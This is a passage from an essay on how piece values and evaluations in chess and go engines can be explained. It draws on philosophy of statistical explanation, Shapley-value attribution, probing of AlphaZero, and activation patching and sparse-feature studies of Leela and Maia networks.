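Marc Lange, another philosopher of science, makes the best-developed case that statistics can sometimes explain a fact without citing any causes. His main example is regression toward the mean. The students with the lowest scores on one exam tend not to have the lowest scores on the next, because the two sets of scores are imperfectly correlated. Lange describes such an explanation as an appeal to "a statistical fact of life" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He adds in *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (2022) that only facts about a group can be explained this way, so the explanation doesn't cover one student's improvement.

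Suppose a programmer tuning an engine tests 100 equally strong versions with slightly different queen values. Each plays 1,000 games against the same opponent, with a true expected score of 50% and a third of the games drawn. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 53%. In a second test, the same version will score about 50% on average. The drop occurs because the programmer picked the version with the luckiest results, whatever its queen value. This answers the part of the play question about why the number that did best in testing so often does worse afterwards.

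Povich and Craver, in *Review of Marc Lange, Because Without Cause*, object that such explanations can also be reversed. One could equally say that the two exams are imperfectly related because the lowest scorers on the first tended not to be the lowest on the second. That pattern is good evidence of an imperfect relation, but it doesn't explain it. They suspect that Lange's examples are causal explanations with most of the detail removed, which describe how a system behaves by default when its causes involve chance. The tuning example gives them some support. The direction of explanation seems obvious there because everyone knows the scores came from a limited number of games with variable results.

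Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, argues that causal detail can't deepen an explanation by regression. Lange had allowed that the separate causal histories could together explain the same facts, but Witteveen thinks this misunderstands what regression explains. Witteveen's point looks right for the tuning example. Going through all 100,000 games move by move would account for every score, but it wouldn't improve the explanation of why the top scorer fell back.

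More detail does help explain the queen's value. Regression toward the mean happens in chess, go and exams alike, but the queen's value depends on the rules of the game, even on how the pawns move. A fact that holds wherever there is chance can't explain why the queen is worth more pawns under some rules than under others. So even if Lange is right that some explanations are purely statistical, "the queen is worth nine pawns because that is the average" isn't one of them.

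### What counts as explaining the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a definition for research on neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to recover a network's actual algorithm, should produce explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself and not the larger system around it.
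- **Ontic:** they refer to things that really exist in the network, and not just to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they follow the causes from input to output without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanation by statistical relevance, such as explaining ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature. "Nine fits the results best" fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it describes no step between the board and the score. Six weights summarise 10,000 games, but they count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand, which a zip file generally doesn't.

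They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activity in the network's layers. Suppose a formula with six piece weights reproduced a network's score for every position in a test set. The formula would be behaviourally faithful on those positions, but explanatorily faithful only if the network also counts the pieces and adds up their weights. A network that counted attacked squares instead could give the same scores if attacked squares and piece counts happened to be correlated in the test set.

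This is a demanding answer to the role question, but it mostly doesn't address the others. The explanations are model-level, so they don't cover the search, which is needed to explain why Stockfish plays as well as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr whose highest level concerns what a computation is for and why it is appropriate, which is close to the play question. But their test of faithfulness applies to the level below, the algorithm, so an exact account of how an engine applies its penalty for a queen on b7 would pass even if the penalty were a bad idea.

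### Saphra and the history of training

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra thinks it is a mistake to study only the finished network. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way, which nobody can answer without knowing the model's origins. She compares training to evolution. An animal can have parts that no longer do anything, like the human tailbone, and a biologist who ignored its ancestry might invent a purpose for them. Most researchers still study networks as finished objects, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

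Her best example comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising that class. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, cites later work that found the neurons to be a leftover from early training.

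Saphra doesn't think experiments on a finished network solve the problem. Switching off a neuron may damage a network's French because the neuron interacts with many others, not because it specializes in French. Watching training provides a further check, since a structure and the ability it supports should appear together. In one type of language model, an internal structure that reflects grammar appeared suddenly, and the model's command of difficult grammar improved immediately afterwards. Biderman and colleagues report that researchers then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

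In *Interpretability Creationism*, her 2023 essay in The Gradient, she accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when a certain property is present, can be established from the finished model without its history. She also accepts that causal claims need interventions as well as observation.

How much the history matters for a piece value depends on how the programmer fitted it. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights for a given collection of positions. Any method that finds it will give the same queen value, whatever the starting point, so the order of the steps doesn't help explain the result. Österlund's method instead starts from the engine's existing weights and stops when no single step reduces the error. If a feature never occurs in the tuning positions, changing its weight can't reduce the error, so the weight stays where the programmer first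 put it. In the finished program that weight looks like any other, but it is based only on the programmer's old guess. The first premise of the argument that the statistic is enough is false for that weight, and one could discover this only from the history of the tuning. Saphra's case is even stronger for a large network, where training can settle on many different solutions.

Her approach answers the training question, and it can correct mistaken answers to the role question, as it did for the cat neurons. Whether it also answers the game question depends on where the history of training begins. Biderman and colleagues point out that every theory takes some things as given, which a deeper theory may later derive, as physicists came to explain temperature by the motion of particles. A history of AlphaZero's training that starts from the results of its games takes the queen's strength as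 given, while one that starts from the rules would have to derive it.

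## Dividing an evaluation among pieces and concepts

Engine analysts usually take a single position and try to work out how much each piece contributes to its score. Researchers call this attribution, which means dividing a program's output among parts of its input. Attribution is easy with Shannon's formula because each piece adds a fixed amount. A neural network's score isn't a sum of separate amounts for each piece, so the analyst has to choose how to divide it, and the choice affects the answer.

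### Taking a piece off the board

The oldest method is to remove a piece and score the position again. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) traces it to chess teaching, where writers such as Dvoretsky encourage players to imagine a position without one of its pieces. Tang and colleagues used the same method with an engine to value pieces for *PAWN*.

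Values found this way often don't add up to the position's score. Chess players generally think two bishops are worth more together than apart, because together they cover squares of both colours. Suppose either bishop alone adds 3 pawns to a side's score and both together add 6.5. Removing either bishop from the pair then lowers the score by 3.5, so the two values sum to 7 and count the half-pawn bonus twice. Adding each bishop to a board without the other gives two values of 3, which sum to 6 and leave the bonus out.

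Removing one piece at a time can also undervalue pieces. If either of two rooks could force a win without the other, removing just one would change nothing. Each rook would get a value of zero, even though removing both would lose the win.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which comes from the part of game theory that studies how to divide joint earnings, avoids both problems. The analyst adds the pieces to the board one at a time, notes how much the score changes when a particular piece arrives, and averages that change over every possible order. For piece $i$ out of $n$,

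$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

where $f$ is the score and $S$ is the set of pieces added before $i$ in that order.

The light-squared bishop raises the evaluation by 3 if it is added to the board before the dark-squared bishop and by 3.5 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.25. The dark-squared bishop also gets 3.25, and the two values sum to 6.5, the total change from adding both bishops. Shapley values always sum to the total change, because the individual changes do so in every order.

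Spinnato divided a position's evaluation among its individual pieces with SHAP, a widely used method that splits a model's output among its inputs using Shapley values. The kings always stay on the board because engines can't score a position without them. The Lichess formula converts Stockfish's centipawn scores into White's winning chances, and a board with only the two kings counts as 50%.

In one example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, while Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6. The position is level. The table shows what the e4 rook adds to White's chances, depending on which pieces are already on the board.

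| Already on the board, besides the kings | Without the e4 rook | With it | Gain in points | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 98.3% | 48.3 | 1/3 |
| The e3 rook | 98% | 99.7% | 1.7 | 1/6 |
| The queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | 26.0 | 1/6 |
| The e3 rook and the queen | 28.3% | 50% | 21.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 28 points. The same calculation gives 28 for the e3 rook and −56 for the queen, so the three values add up to zero, as they should for a level position. Removing pieces one at a time from the full board instead gives 21.7, 22.3 and −49.7, which add up to −5.7.

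The Shapley value achieves this by including boards that have little to do with the position. More than half of the e4 rook's 28 points come from the first row, where White has a rook against a bare king and wins easily. In the actual position, Black's queen pins that rook to White's king. Spinnato describes a Shapley value as measuring statistical relevance across hypothetical positions, and warns that it isn't the change that removing the piece would cause.

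### How well piece attributions work

Most of Spinnato's examples agree with what a chess player would expect. In one position, a white rook with room to move adds 56 points to White's chances, while a black rook shut in by pawns adds only 32 to Black's. In another, a bishop pins Black's queen to the king, and the queen gets a smaller value than Black's rook. In a third, a white pawn on f4 lowers White's chances by about 16 points, because White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards if the pawn weren't in the way.

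The values describe the whole engine, not just its network. Spinnato let Stockfish 17.1 search the original position for five seconds and each altered one for a tenth of a second. The pawn on f4 gets its negative value because the search finds those checkmates.

The method also needs awkward workarounds. Removing a piece can leave an illegal position, such as one where the player to move could capture the king. Spinnato's program then gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it counts it as 50%. Switching the turn can decide a chess game, so this could distort the average considerably. The number of boards is also a problem. With 14 pieces besides the kings, there are 16,384 possible boards, which take around five minutes and are about the practical limit. At the start of a game there are 30 such pieces and over a billion boards, so the program would have to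 rely on a small sample.

Such attributions are hard to check in chess because nobody knows the right values. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) used Breakthrough, a simpler game in which two players race pawn-like pieces across a small board. Pálsson trained an AlphaZero-style network to play it, then removed the piece that each attribution method ranked highest or lowest and let the network continue playing against itself.

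In positions that the network scored as level, the player to move won 51% of the games. Removing the piece ranked highest by single-piece removal cut this to 31%, while removing the piece with the highest Shapley value cut it to 38%. Single-piece removal did better here, as expected, because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. But when Pálsson removed the lowest-ranked piece instead, the win rate fell to 46% using the single-piece ranking and rose to 58% using the Shapley ranking. So the Shapley values were better at finding pieces the player could do without.

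Pálsson also compared how much importance each method gave the piece that went on to win the race, two moves by each side before it won. Single-piece removal gave this piece the least importance of any method tested, and Shapley values were among the methods that gave it the most. Removal probably gave it so little because a second piece could often have won instead, as with the two rooks that could each win alone.

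### Breaking a go score into groups of stones

In go, a stone matters mostly because of the shape it forms with others, so a value for each stone leaves out a lot. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, therefore tried to divide KataGo's value output among groups of stones. They measured the score $v$ as the log-odds of a win for White. The effect of a group $S$, beyond the effects of all the smaller groups inside it, is

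$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the stones in $T$ remain out of those under study. For the two bishops, this gives 6.5 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0.5, which is exactly the bonus for the pair. The Shapley value splits each such effect equally among the members of the group, so each bishop gets 3 + 0.25.

This formula describes groups that have an effect only when every stone is present. Zhou and colleagues added a second type, for groups that have an effect when at least one stone is present. The score alone doesn't determine how much of it belongs to each type, so their program chose the split that minimized the total size of the effects. It also allowed for a little noise in the network's output.

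The researchers studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the other stones in place. Between 80% and 85% of the effects were negligible, which they took as confirmation that a small number of patterns explains the score. But ten stones form 1,023 possible groups, and each can have both types of effect, so the remaining 15% to 20% would be about 300 to 400 effects. That is a lot for anyone to read, and it covers only ten stones on one board.

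Most of the effects that mattered also involved many stones. In one comparison, patterns of three stones from one board also appeared on another, but a pattern of eight stones didn't. A go player can't learn much from a pattern that occurs on only one board.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias in KataGo's scores to its training data. Go players take turns, so KataGo learned from boards with similar numbers of black and white stones. Removing stones at random can leave far more of one colour than the other, and KataGo's score for such a board is biased.

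The formula could assign effects to groups of stones even if their shape didn't affect the score. Suppose the score depended only on how many extra stones White had, with 0 for none, 2 for one, 3 for two and 3.5 for three. The formula would give every pair of extra stones an effect of −1 and the group of three an effect of +0.5, because the score levels off as stones are added. With more stones, the same levelling off can produce effects for larger groups.

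The researchers developed a correction for the bias. They also looked for smaller sets of stones that many of the large patterns share, and compared the values of these sets with the judgement of professional players. Many of the values agreed with the players' judgement, and a few conflicted with it. The conflicts could reflect new knowledge about go or errors caused by unfamiliar boards, and the attribution alone isn't enough to tell which.

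Chess has the same problem. A player who loses a queen has usually captured something in return or started an attack, so a position with a queen simply missing is unlike most of what a network trains on. This may partly explain the queen's low value in *PAWN*, but not entirely, since Pav's similar value came from the results of actual games.

### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

Chess players also explain positions with concepts such as king safety, which no single piece accounts for. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues carried out the first large study of such concepts in a chess network. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saving copies during training, and tested each copy for the terms in Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and for 116 simpler concepts of their own, such as whether a side has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the activity of each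 of the network's 20 layers, using positions from 100,000 human games.

By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. The probes' accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

In 12 of the probe's largest errors, its prediction was much better for White than Stockfish's score, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because its quiescence search follows them. AlphaZero has no separate search for captures, so its network apparently has to account for them.

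Some of the probes' successes are little evidence of what the network learned. McGrath and colleagues could read the number of each player's pieces from every layer at every stage of training, even at the start, when the network's weights were random and its evaluations meaningless. The piece counts were already in the input, and the random layers preserved them. The difference between the two sides' counts is more informative, because the probes could predict it only after training.

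A low score is also hard to interpret. Stockfish's term for threats, for example, combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. A network that detected every threat but weighted them differently from Stockfish would score low. For some terms, including threats, the probes did best on an early layer and much worse on later ones. The researchers suggest that the network uses this information for further calculation and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

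### Piece values from the network's output

To connect the concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation, McGrath and colleagues fitted a piece-count formula to the output of the value head, almost the same formula that Tomašev and colleagues had fitted to game results. Early in training the weights were far from the traditional piece values, but from about 128,000 steps they were close.

They then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's terms. Material began to predict the value head's output at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to do so only at 32,000.

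The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, came to a similar view by watching games between the saved copies before he saw any of these numbers. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, while the copy from 32,000 steps valued them soundly. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

It is tempting to conclude that AlphaZero had discovered the traditional piece values. But the value head's output $v(s)$ is already an estimate of the average result from position $s$, and the fit averages these estimates again over all positions with the same piece differences $d$. If the estimates are accurate,

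$$\mathbb{E}[v(s) \mid d] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]\,\big|\, d\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[z \mid d]$$

A fit to the games themselves would estimate the right-hand side. Any program that predicted results accurately would therefore give similar piece values, even if nothing inside it corresponded to the value of a queen. The equation holds exactly only if both fits use the same positions and the same players. It does not hold exactly here, because AlphaZero's estimates are for its own games and the positions came from human games.

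The researchers also minimised the absolute error, because they found that the squared error underestimated the piece weights. Calling a weight an underestimate requires an expected value to compare it with, so the agreement with traditional piece values is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The change in the weights over training is better evidence, because the method stayed the same.

### Stockfish's network and its handwritten evaluation

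For a while, Stockfish contained both a neural network and its old handwritten evaluation, so the two could be compared directly. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) scored 100,000 positions with both, using Stockfish 14.1. Later versions dropped the handwritten evaluation.

They first fitted piece values to each set of scores. The values fitted to the handwritten evaluation's scores were slightly above the traditional ones, and those fitted to the network's were slightly below. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error made little difference.

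They then tried to predict the network's score from the 13 terms of the handwritten evaluation. They used Shapley values to divide $r^2$ among the terms, where $r^2$ is the share of the score's variation across all the positions that the terms account for. The resulting figures therefore describe the whole collection, and 0.41 for material doesn't mean that material contributes 0.41 pawns to the score of any particular position.

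| Term | Network's score | Handwritten score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (combinations such as two bishops) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| The other six terms | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

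The handwritten column adds up to 1 because that evaluation is the sum of its terms. The network's column adds up to about 0.75, yet Pálsson and Björnsson also report that the terms account for less than half the variation in the network's score. These two figures ought to match, and it isn't clear why they don't. By either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms doesn't account for a good part of the network's evaluation.

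The low figure for king safety could mean that the network gives king safety little weight, or that it assesses it in some other way. To find out, the researchers looked at positions where the network and the handwritten formula gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network's evaluation was more realistic. They concluded that the network assesses king safety in a different and better way.

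Threats show even more clearly that a low attribution may only mean the analyst's formula for a concept is poor. The handwritten term for threats accounts for almost none of the network's score. But in the positions where the evaluations disagreed, the network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the handwritten version could find only by searching.

### Testing whether a concept matters

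Pálsson later tested whether the concepts that probes find easily are the ones that matter for playing strength. Pálsson retrained Stockfish's network several times, each time leaving out all positions of one kind, such as those where only one side has two bishops. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions.

Training the network without positions where only one side had a queen lowered its rating by 32 Elo points. The loss was 22 points for positions where only one side had a pair of bishops, and 10 for positions where only one side had a pair of knights. Probes of the ordinary network detected the bishop and knight pairs with nearly the same accuracy, even though leaving out the bishop positions lowered the rating about twice as much. The Elo losses are an imperfect measure too, because leaving out positions also removes whatever else the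 network could have learned from them.

Across the six concepts tested, the accuracy of linear probes had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss in Elo, which could easily arise by chance with so few concepts. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the network had trained without the concept was a better guide to the loss. With a small neural network as the probe, this drop had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss, but measuring it requires retraining the whole network for each concept.

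The retrained network that had never trained on a position with queens on only one side still valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than the ordinary network did. Its queen value can't be an average over such positions, so it must have come from others, perhaps those with two queens against one or those where a player was about to lose a queen. Piece values fitted to the network's output can't show how it combines such experience into a score. That would take experiments on its internal activity.

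## Tracing the computation inside chess and go networks

Researchers experiment on a network's internal activity by changing a number partway through its computation and observing the effect on its output. They have done this mostly with Leela's networks, and mostly to study how a network chooses a move rather than how it scores a position.

Leela's recent networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list in each of its 15 layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's, and then a small feed-forward network processes each square's list separately. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares, and the strength of a link sets how much information it carries. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, one term in a head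 strengthens links to important pieces and another strengthens links to squares a rook's move away. Together they give a white rook's square a strong link to the square of a pinned black knight. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using only the lists for the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on.

### How to test whether a part matters

In one puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate on the third move, counting Black's, by moving a rook to h4. A researcher might want to know whether the network chooses the knight move because it has computed something about the rook's later move to h4.

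Activation patching tests this in four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Change the board slightly so that the knight move no longer works, run the network again and save its internal activity.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the list for h4 with the one saved from the altered board.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see how far the probability of the knight move falls.

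A large fall means the list for h4 held information the network needed. The altered board in this puzzle differs from the original at h6, so any difference in the list for h4 must come from what the earlier layers computed.

A researcher can also remove an attention link by setting its strength to zero. For example, cutting the link that carries information from h4 to g6 in one head leaves the rest of the network unchanged, although later layers then receive different inputs.

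Steering changes how strongly a feature is present. If $h$ is the activity on a square, $W$ is the feature's direction and $a$ is how active the feature is, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution, $\alpha = 1$ doubles it, and $\alpha = -2$ reverses its direction without changing its size. A researcher can also copy a feature's activity to a square where the feature was inactive.

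### The 2024 evidence that Leela uses future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied patching and link removal to a Leela network with 109 million parameters. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a network with 390,000 parameters didn't.

The researchers used the same small network to choose the altered boards. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly affected the small network's output. Such a change should affect a calculation of the winning line but have little effect on simple rules of thumb.

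Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect on each board averaged only 0.55.

They then found a head in layer 12 that often links the landing squares of the first and third moves. In about 30% of puzzles, this link was the strongest of the head's 4,096. Removing it lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would turn a probability of 50% into 18%. This is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million links, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles.

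Another 78 heads have links that closely follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked the information they carry from the square where that piece lands. This reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece would do from its new square. Its input already includes, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so it didn't have to learn the moves from nothing.

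A probe predicted the landing square of the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

The choice of puzzles limits how far these results apply. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where removing the special link mattered less than removing the rest of that head's links. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several lines. A network that uses future moves internally can still get the answer wrong, since Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles that a network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong.

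The most relevant result for a learned evaluation is in an appendix to the published version, where Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measured the value head's probability of a win, and found similar results. For example, disabling the layer-12 head reduced the log-odds of a win by 0.49. The value head learned to predict average results, but in these puzzles its prediction partly depends on information about one particular future move. This is good evidence that such a network has some reason for its score beyond a stored average, though it doesn't show how the network values a queen.

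### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. Patching any single head had little effect when all three moves landed on different squares. The mechanism found in 2024 therefore applies mostly to sacrifices, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines without checkmate, another head in the same layer seems to play a similar role.

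The network also represents later moves, though less clearly. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, better than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz collected 609 positions where it gave two good moves about equal probability. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that it represents both lines and that later moves in each affect the choice.

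Cruz couldn't determine whether the network plans or only matches complicated patterns. The network could be responding to a familiar type of sacrifice, including where the next piece usually lands, without working through the moves in order. The strong dependence on the type of puzzle makes this a serious possibility.

### Replacing Leela's layers with sparse features

Jenner and Cruz tested for something they already had in mind. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to break a whole Leela network, BT4, into parts people can understand. BT4 is newer and stronger than the network from 2024.

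For every layer, they trained one substitute for the feed-forward network and another for the attention heads. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. For the feed-forward network, the substitute computes

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

where $x$ is the activity on a square and $K = 30$. The first step scores every feature and sets all but the 30 highest scores to zero. The second step adds up those features' directions, each multiplied by its score, to approximate the original output. The substitute for attention works across squares, and researchers can see which squares each feature draws on.

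The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of every part they replace, but for some parts they could miss almost 40%. So they don't yet give the complete chain of causes that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of an explanation.

To check what a feature represents, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for it and compared the rule with the feature's activity on real positions. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. The table lists some of their features.

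| What the feature seems to represent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares a bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares an opponent's rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
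| The square where the network's preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| High predicted value (above 0.8) | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low predicted value (below −0.8) | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The simple features match their rules well, while the tactical ones often don't. Low recall may mean that a feature represents something narrower than its description. The threat feature, for example, could respond to only one kind of queen threat, with other features responding to the rest. The researchers chose features they could interpret, so the table doesn't show how much of the network people can understand. In a separate test, three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the feed-forward substitutes averaged 4.15 and those from attention 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original units.

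The two features for predicted value come closest to an evaluation. Both are in the last layer, and each tends to be active on every square when the network rates the position as nearly won or nearly lost. But the rules for these features use the network's predicted value, not the results of games. A precision of 89.9% therefore measures how well the feature matches the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The features may only record a value that earlier layers have already computed, and the study doesn't trace what activates them.

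### A mate in one that the network didn't choose

Lin and colleagues traced moves instead. For a given move, they removed each active feature in turn and recorded the change in the move's probability. They kept the features with the largest effects (200 in their main example) and measured how removing each one changed later features. The resulting map shows how features on the board lead to a move.

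In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it split its probability among three moves, with slightly more on a pawn capture on g7. The table shows the probabilities in the original position, after removing White's g2 pawn from the board, and after removing only the feature that detects that pawn.

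| Move | Original | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The checkmate works with or without the g2 pawn, but the network is much less likely to play it when the pawn is there. Removing a single feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, which is strong evidence that the network uses this feature to represent the pawn.

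According to the researchers, the pawn makes White's queen appear protected and White's position appear safe, so the network prefers a more cautious move. Removing the pawn's feature did reduce the activity of a queen-exchange feature by 37%. But steering the queen-exchange feature directly, with $\alpha = -2$, raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn's feature. The researchers say their experiments establish a causal chain, but the queen-exchange step accounts for little of the effect, and most of the pawn's influence probably works in other ways.

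Their test of Black's defence is more convincing. Black's rook on f7 would protect h7 if Black's own knight on g7 weren't in the way. The feature for squares the rook covers is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, the probability of checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the network uses the feature to check whether the pawn has a defender.

Three features in different layers carry information about the bishop on d3 to the square h7. Cutting those links only reduced the probability of checkmate to 23.4%. This small effect can be misleading because other features may carry the same information. Steering the three features with $\alpha = -2$ reduced the probability to 0.7%, but that pushes their activity in the opposite direction, so it may exaggerate how much the network normally relies on them.

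Across many positions, the network mostly uses different features for different moves. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves, and the overlap works out to roughly 13 features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was about 3. They also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, and found features for the rook's attack on h4 that pass information back to g6. This finding supports the 2024 result with a different method and a newer network.

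### Skill level and depth

A network may use different parts under different conditions, even when its weights stay the same. Litman showed this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), using Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built to predict human moves. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert.

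The version that Litman studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. At every hundred points from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

This rose from 3.13 to 3.63 for rook forks, moves where a rook attacks the king and queen at once. Knight forks shifted the most, by 0.88 layers in the positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at all ratings. At the highest rating, two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much as at the lowest and made up 30% of the total effect for knight forks.

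Blunders became less likely as the rating rose, yet their average depth also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, so greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift. An account of how Maia-3 handles forks at one rating may therefore be incomplete at another.

Even a head with a large effect is easy to misinterpret. In a smaller version of Maia-3, removing one head in layer 5 cut the score of knight forks by 2.78, so the head at first looked like a fork detector. Litman (2026) then repeated the test on pawn forks in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* and found almost no effect. Further tests suggested that the head adjusts the scores of knight moves in general, raising useful ones and lowering pointless ones.

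The head's effect also depends on which piece the knight attacks. For attacks that achieve nothing, such as one on a piece that can simply move away, removing the head raised the move's score by 0.56 for a queen and 0.13 for a rook, made almost no difference for a bishop, and lowered the score by 0.11 for a pawn. The head therefore lowers the score of an empty attack more when the target is more valuable, but the effects are far from proportional to the traditional piece values of 9, 5, 3 and 1.

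### Go networks and players' terms

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compared the activity of two go networks with people's written comments on the same positions. One network had learned to imitate human moves, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. The comments came from 9,524 games that volunteers had reviewed for other players.

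For each of 30 go terms, the researchers used a probe to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position used that term. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment used the term above one whose comment didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
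| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
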